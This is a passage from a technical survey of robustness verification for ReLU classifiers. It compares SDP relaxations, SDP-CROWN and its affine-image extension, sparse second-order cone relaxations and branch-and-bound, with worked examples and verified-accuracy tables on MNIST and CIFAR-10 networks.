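| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
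| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three remedies helped little. Two rescaled the matrix or the network's weights, and the third replaced ReLU with a relaxation based on leaky ReLU. The existing methods failed on 41% of the problems, and removing the intervals solved 88% of those.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the intervals on hidden units harm numerical stability and bring little benefit. The table clearly shows the harm, but other experiments contradict the claim of little benefit. Raghunathan and colleagues failed to certify more than 90% of their test images without these intervals, and Dathathri and colleagues raised verified accuracy by eight percentage points by tightening them. Ueda and colleagues found that removing the intervals loosened the bound only slightly, but measured this on narrow networks and only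 where all methods had converged. On wider networks, removing the intervals could make the SDP solvable but too loose to prove robustness.

First-order solvers also have this problem, although their bounds remain valid. Suppose we want an upper bound on z subject to z² ≤ 0, so the true maximum is 0. With multiplier μ, the best provable bound is the smallest t for which t − z + μz² is never negative, which is 1/(4μ). A multiplier of 25 proves that z ≤ 0.01, but no finite multiplier proves that z ≤ 0. A solver that stops early therefore returns a valid but loose bound. Ueda and colleagues expect the problem to affect first-order methods more than interior-point methods, but they did not test first-order methods. The solver of Dathathri and colleagues also cannot drop the intervals, because its eigenvalue correction depends on them.

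All of these tests used fully connected networks. The example network has only three hidden layers, well below the depth at which the narrow networks failed, but width may matter too. Ueda and colleagues also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification research, which had two to nine layers of 100 units. The smallest eigenvalue was at or near zero in all four.

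## Replacing the semidefinite constraint with local conditions

Even a solver that doesn't store the matrix can take hours to solve the SDP for a convolutional network, because it works towards an eigenvalue condition that involves every unit. Several newer verifiers replace this condition with simpler ones, each involving only one layer or one pair of variables. Their bounds remain valid but can be looser than the SDP bound.

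### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes an upper bound on the margin in one backward pass through the network:

1. Start with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output z with a straight line in its weighted sum s. If z has a positive coefficient, use the upper line of its triangle. If the coefficient is negative, use a lower line z ≥ αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
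3. Express the weighted sums in terms of the previous layer, which multiplies the coefficients by Wᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the input, then maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set. There is a formula for this maximum for both boxes and balls.

To construct the triangles, the verifier needs a range for each weighted sum, which it finds by starting the same kind of pass at that unit. A widely used version, α-CROWN, also improves the values of α by gradient steps.

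For example, take a signal of three numbers in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and a convolution with the kernel (1, 1). The weighted sums are s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃. Let the margin be 4z₁ + z₂. When both units are active, the margin equals 4x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃. Its maximum over the ball is the length of the vector (4, 5, 1), about 6.48, which is the true optimum.

Each weighted sum ranges from −√2 to √2, so the upper line is z ≤ s/2 + √2/2. The pass therefore gives

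4z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2s₁ + ½s₂ + 3.54 = 2x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 3.54.

The linear part is at most 3.24 on the ball, and adding the constant 3.54 gives a bound of 6.78. The constant comes from the intervals alone, which allow both weighted sums to reach √2 together, although no input in the ball does this.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps the backward pass and tightens only the constant. Suppose that the weighted sums of a layer with n units lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, and that we want to bound the sum of the outputs. Since ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2,

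Σzᵢ = ½Σsᵢ + ½Σ|sᵢ|.

The intervals allow every |sᵢ| to equal ρ, which makes the constant nρ/2. Within the ball, Σ|sᵢ| is at most √n·ρ, so a constant of √n·ρ/2 is enough. The improvement is a factor of √n, which would be 56 for the 3,136 units in the first layer of the example network. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that their constant is the smallest valid one and that the improvement can't exceed √n. They have no such guarantee for other centres or for whole networks.

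For a ball with centre ŝ, output coefficients c and slopes g, the bound is

Σcᵢzᵢ ≤ Σgᵢsᵢ + ½[λ(ρ² − |ŝ|²) + (1/λ)Σφᵢ²],

where φᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ + λŝᵢ, gᵢ − λŝᵢ, 0) and λ is any positive number. It comes from an SDP with one 3 × 3 matrix per unit, covering the constant 1 and the positive and negative parts of sᵢ. Only the ball constraint links the units, and λ is its multiplier. For a fixed λ, the rest of the dual problem has a closed-form solution, so the verifier never runs an SDP solver. It optimises one extra number per layer, whereas a full SDP would need about n².

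The largest network in the 2025 experiments classifies CIFAR-10 images and has about 65,500 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At a radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%. The PGD upper bound was 72.5%. On the example network at radius 0.3, SDP-CROWN verified 81.5%, close to the upper bound of 84.5%, taking 12 seconds per image, while α-CROWN verified none.

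Much of this success comes from the training. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants, and the norm product alone then verified 77.5% of images on the example network and 47.5% on the large one. The retrained example network classifies only 87.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for two copies trained without this restriction.

On the small fully connected MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images, far below the full SDP verifier's 53%. The 53% may be too high, though, because Chiu and colleagues (2026) list a PGD upper bound of 50.5% for what appears to be the same network and radius. If the test images were also the same, the full SDP verifier must have accepted some images that are not robust.

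### Layers that stretch directions unequally

SDP-CROWN obtains a ball for the next layer by multiplying the radius by the weight matrix's largest singular value. In the three-number example, the singular values are √3 and 1, so the possible pairs (s₁, s₂) fill an ellipse with half-axes √3 and 1, while the ball has radius √3 in every direction. For a ball centred at zero, the best constant is the radius times the length of φ, here √3 times the length of (2, ½), or 3.57. The bound of 6.81 is slightly worse than the one from the intervals. Even a bound that only has to hold where the ball and the intervals overlap is at least 6.57.

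The problem is more severe in the first layer of the example network, which turns 784 pixels into 3,136 weighted sums. The set of possible sums has zero width in at least 2,352 directions, but the ball has its full width in each. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses ellipsoids, which can have a different width for each unit but cannot tilt. Chiu and colleagues show that such an ellipsoid can still be too wide by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the rescaled weight matrix.

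The excess also grows from layer to layer. The norm product is 1.14 for the retrained example network, but 514 and 1,132 for the two copies without that training. The ball hardly restricts the later layers of those two copies.

SDP-CROWN's bounds are also somewhat looser because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which optimizes them for the intervals. In the three-number example, reducing the slope for s₂ from 0.5 to about 0.05 improves the ball's bound from 6.81 to 6.70.

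### Affine images and diagonal dominance

Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses both problems by optimising the slopes freely and replacing the ball around the weighted sums with an affine image, the set of all Wx + b for x in a ball or ellipsoid. If the input set is an ellipsoid, the affine image is exactly the set of possible weighted sums in the first layer.

The constant can be derived in three steps, here for a set centred at zero, no biases, positive coefficients c and slopes g = c/2:

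1. The part of cᵢzᵢ above the line gᵢsᵢ is φᵢ|sᵢ|, with φᵢ = cᵢ/2. For any multiplier λᵢ > 0, it is at most ½(φᵢ²/λᵢ + λᵢsᵢ²).
2. Collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ. Since s = Wx, the terms λᵢsᵢ² add up to xᵀWᵀΛWx.
3. Write x = Du, where the diagonal matrix D holds the half-axes of the ellipsoid and u has length at most 1. If

σI ⪰ D WᵀΛW D,

meaning that σI minus the right-hand side has no negative eigenvalue, then the sum in step 2 is at most σ. The constant is therefore ½(σ + Σφᵢ²/λᵢ).

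The full theorem covers other centres and slopes and also includes multipliers for the intervals and for an ellipsoid around the weighted sums.

The condition on σ is still semidefinite, and enforcing it exactly at every step would take too long. The original SDP-CROWN meets it by setting σ to the largest multiplier times the square of the largest singular value of WD. This ignores which units have small multipliers. The new method uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M exceeds the largest of the row sums Mᵢᵢ + Σ|Mᵢⱼ|, where the sum runs over j ≠ i. The theorem also holds for scaled row sums,

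Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

for any positive numbers l. The verifier sets σ to the largest scaled row sum, or to zero if they are all negative. The matrix σI − M is then diagonally dominant after rescaling, which guarantees that it has no negative eigenvalue. The verifier optimises l by gradient steps together with the slopes and multipliers.

In the three-number example, D is the identity. With λ₁ = 1.44 and λ₂ = 0.54, the matrix WᵀΛW is

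| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| **x₂** | 1.44 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| **x₃** | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 3.24. The plain row sums are 2.88, 3.96 and 1.08, but with l = (4, 5, 1) all three scaled row sums are 3.24. The table compares the ways of choosing σ, and its last column gives the bound on 4z₁ + z₂ with the best multipliers for each rule, keeping the slopes at 2 and ½.

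| Choice of σ | σ for the matrix above | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest multiplier times squared singular value | 4.32 | 6.81 |
| Plain row sums | 3.96 | 6.78 |
| Scaled row sums | 3.24 | 6.48 |
| Exact eigenvalue | 3.24 | 6.48 |

The scaled row sums recover the true optimum here, while plain row sums do no better than the intervals. Scaling is less effective if the signs in the matrix conflict. For example, three units that compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁, with all multipliers equal to 1, give a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 3, but its absolute row sums are 4, and no choice of l brings the largest below 4. Trained kernels contain both signs, so some loss of tightness is likely.

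Row sums suit convolution because WᵀΛW has nonzero entries only for pairs of inputs that share a window. The GPU code processes all windows in parallel, multiplies the weights of each pair of inputs inside a window, and adds the results to the matching entries. For the first layer of the example network, this takes about 706,000 products, compared with 1.9 billion for a dense matrix product. As in the matrix-free solver, the speed-up comes from skipping zeros, and sharing the kernel saves only memory. About 4% of the entries of WᵀΛW can be nonzero in the first layer, and about 14% in the second.

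### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can make bound propagation complete with branch-and-bound. It picks an undecided ReLU with input s and splits the problem into the cases s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. If a case remains unproven, the verifier splits it again. β-CROWN includes each split's constraint in the backward pass through a multiplier β. α,β-CROWN combines these multipliers with the optimised slopes of α-CROWN. BICCOS adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that link several units.

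There can be very many cases, so the time spent on each one matters. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing implementations compute the ranges of the hidden units once and reuse them in all cases. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, the sizes in the CIFAR-10 version of the example network, recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds per case. The paper's method uses the linear constraints from the splits to tighten the ranges in about 0.3 seconds.

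For example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and that a split adds x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Neither input can then exceed 0, so the box shrinks to [−1, 0] for each input, and the upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ falls from 3 to 0. Using the constraint along with the smaller box lowers the bound to −1. With one constraint and a box, both calculations can be solved exactly with little computation. In some tests, the method reduced the number of cases by 96%. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

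Affine-image SDP-CROWN can also supply the bounds inside branch-and-bound. The verifier optimises the affine-image multipliers and the scaling l before the first split and then keeps them fixed. This avoids recomputing the row sums, the most time-consuming part of computing the bound, for each case.

### Verified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations

Chiu and colleagues tested five convolutional networks trained without restricting their Lipschitz constants. The first two have the same architecture as the example network. The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images and the average time per image.

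| Network and radius | PGD ceiling | Affine-image with branch-and-bound | Affine-image alone | Original SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, 0.15 | 98% | 86.5%, 27 s | 69%, 10 s | 42%, 8 s | 30.5%, 112 s |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5%, 7 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 33%, 8 s | 3.5%, 147 s |
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5%, 40 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 34.5%, 7 s | 25%, 104 s |
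| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49%, 49 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 9%, 8 s | 13.5%, 123 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 42%, 43 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 14.5%, 7 s | 13.5%, 116 s |

On each of these networks, β-CROWN verified one percentage point less than BICCOS, α-CROWN verified at most 5%, and the norm product verified nothing.

On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 points. For the example network, it verified 84% of images in 1.8 seconds each, and with branch-and-bound it reached the upper bound of 84.5%. In these tests the new method used the same propagated ball as SDP-CROWN, so the gains don't show the value of the affine image.

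A separate test on networks with large Lipschitz constants compared bounds on the margin, averaged over 20 images and nine wrong classes. Freeing the slopes, using the affine image and optimising the scaling each tightened the bounds. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for verified accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 9% to 39.5% on CNN-A-Adv comes from the affine image.

The cause of the remaining gap is also uncertain. On CNN-A-Adv, the accuracy verified by the bound alone is 24 points below the upper limit set by the attack. Splitting verifies another 9.5 points, so at least those images were robust. The others may be vulnerable to a stronger attack, or the relaxation may still be too loose. Without a full SDP result on the same network, it is also unclear how much the row sums loosen the bound.

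The current implementation supports only ReLU networks, and its tests don't include pooling. On the five networks in the table, it imposes the affine-image constraint only on the first layer. Errors from the preceding sets would carry over to later layers, and the matrices of those layers have more nonzero entries.

### Sparse second-order cones

Maleki and colleagues instead start from a linear relaxation and add a small part of the lifted matrix. They keep the triangle for every ReLU and select at most 32 products per hidden layer. Up to 16 of these link the layer to the previous one, up to 8 link units within the layer, and up to 8 link units within the previous layer. The example network would have at most 96 products, out of the 15.6 million distinct entries of its lifted matrix.

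For each selected product xᵢzⱼ, the relaxation introduces a new variable η, along with variables ξ and ζ for the two squares. It then imposes two kinds of constraints:

- Four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope, follow from the known ranges of xᵢ and zⱼ.
- The 2 × 2 matrix with ξ and ζ on the diagonal and η in the other two positions must have no negative eigenvalue. This is equivalent to η² ≤ ξζ, with ξ and ζ nonnegative. Two further constraints require ξ ≥ xᵢ² and ζ ≥ zⱼ².

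These quadratic conditions are second-order cone constraints, which solvers can handle much faster than a large semidefinite constraint. The ReLU equation expresses zⱼ² as a weighted sum of products. The relaxation represents the selected products with the new variables and bounds the sum of the others with an interval.

We can compare the result with the full SDP on the network with two inputs and two ReLUs. Set ε = 1 and select all products. For the first unit, the ReLU equation is ζ₁ = η₁₁ + η₂₁, where η₁₁ stands for x₁z₁ and η₂₁ for x₂z₁. The envelopes give η₁₁ ≤ z₁ and η₂₁ ≤ 2 + 2x₂ − z₁, so

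z₁² ≤ ζ₁ ≤ 2 + 2x₂.

Similarly, z₂² ≤ 2 − 2x₂. Therefore z₁ + z₂ is at most 2√2, or about 2.83, and the relaxation attains this value. The linear bound was 3, the SDP bound was 2.41 and the true optimum was 2. Even with every product selected, the 2 × 2 conditions achieve less than a third of the SDP's improvement over the linear bound.

The selection depends on the image and the wrong class. The verifier gives priority to undecided units with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. Its score for a product between layers includes the weight connecting the two units, so in a convolution layer it selects only inputs inside the unit's window. The limit of 16 products happens to equal the number of pixels in a first-layer window of the example network, so the products could cover the whole ReLU equation of one unit there, but only about 2% of the equation of a fully connected unit with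 784 inputs. Maleki and colleagues don't otherwise use the convolutional structure.

Maleki and colleagues report their largest gain on a small MNIST network with two 3 × 3 convolution layers. At ε = 0.010, the cone relaxation verified 86.67% of images, while the linear verifier verified none. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same design, the cone relaxation verified 41.02% at ε = 0.001, compared with 2% for the linear verifier.

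The products may not explain all of this gain. The linear verifier uses an approximate dual method, while a conic solver computes the optimum of the cone relaxation, including its linear part. The theorem that orders the two relaxations also assumes that they use the same intervals. Running the conic solver without any products would separate these effects. The perturbations are also small, with ε = 0.010, a tenth of the usual MNIST test value.

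The only comparison with a full SDP is on the fully connected network with 500 hidden units, at ε = 0.1. The cone relaxation verified 52.31% of images in 0.31 minutes each, while the SDP verified 86.15% in 329 minutes. The gap on convolutional networks is therefore unknown.

The cone relaxation can also reduce the number of SDPs to solve. In a procedure called CORE, the verifier tries the linear, cone and SDP relaxations in turn for each wrong class, and moves on to the next class as soon as one succeeds. If the SDP fails for one class, the verifier skips the remaining classes. On the 500-unit network, this kept the verified accuracy at 86.15% and reduced the average time to 71 minutes, or 45 minutes with a faster version of the SDP stage. The remaining SDPs are as large as before, so any that are too large for the solver still could not be solved.

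### Is branch-and-bound enough?

The speed and completeness of α,β-CROWN are a strong objection to using SDP relaxations for ℓ∞ perturbations. The perturbation set is a box, which intervals describe exactly, and Chiu and colleagues cite a proof that bound propagation is essentially optimal for each unit in this setting. In earlier experiments, the full SDP's large gains were over linear programs without splitting, so they don't show that it improves on α,β-CROWN.

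The cone relaxation performs about as well as α,β-CROWN on networks trained to be easy to verify. In 18 comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which include the example network's architecture, the difference in verified accuracy ranged from 0.3 points in favour of α,β-CROWN to 2.7 points in favour of the cone relaxation. Average times on MNIST were similar, at 43 seconds for the cone relaxation and 40 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, the cone relaxation was slower, averaging 305 seconds compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

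These results don't show that the cone relaxation is better. The largest difference on MNIST is eight of 300 images, and α,β-CROWN ran on an older graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, with limits of 120 seconds and 10,000 cases per wrong class. More time or a larger card could change the ranking. For each MNIST training method, the paper also lists the same clean accuracy at two training perturbation sizes, which suggests an error in that column.

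The cone relaxation has a clearer advantage when α,β-CROWN runs out of memory. On the two copies of the example network that α,β-CROWN could not finish at ε = 0.15, the cone relaxation verified 8% and 7.33% of images. The upper bounds from PGD were 32% and 34.33%, so it left most of the possibly robust images undecided. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that α,β-CROWN might finish with more memory or different settings.

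For ℓ2 perturbations, the objection does not hold for the convolutional networks tested so far. On the adversarially trained copy of the example network, β-CROWN verified 2.5% of images in an average of 147 seconds, close to the 150-second limit. The affine-image bound verified 90.5% in 4 seconds without any splitting. Both ran on the same server with RTX 4090 graphics cards. The 2025 experiments used an older V100 card and a 300-second limit, but β-CROWN's result on the retrained example network was almost the same, at 16% in 2025 and 16.5% in 2026, so a moderately longer time limit is unlikely to close the gap. Poor configuration is also unlikely to explain it, because one of β-CROWN's developers co-wrote both SDP-CROWN papers.

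Branch-and-bound beat the original SDP-CROWN in some cases. In the 2025 comparison on the small fully connected network, GCP-CROWN, a version with cutting planes, verified 41% of images, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. BICCOS also beat SDP-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv. Chiu and colleagues left GCP-CROWN out of the 2026 comparison because they found it could not generate suitable cuts for ℓ2 perturbations.

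Branch-and-bound also works well with SDP-derived bounds. On the example network with standard training, adding branch-and-bound to the affine-image bound raised verified accuracy from 69% to 86.5%. Branch-and-bound with the interval-based bounds of β-CROWN reached only 29.5%.
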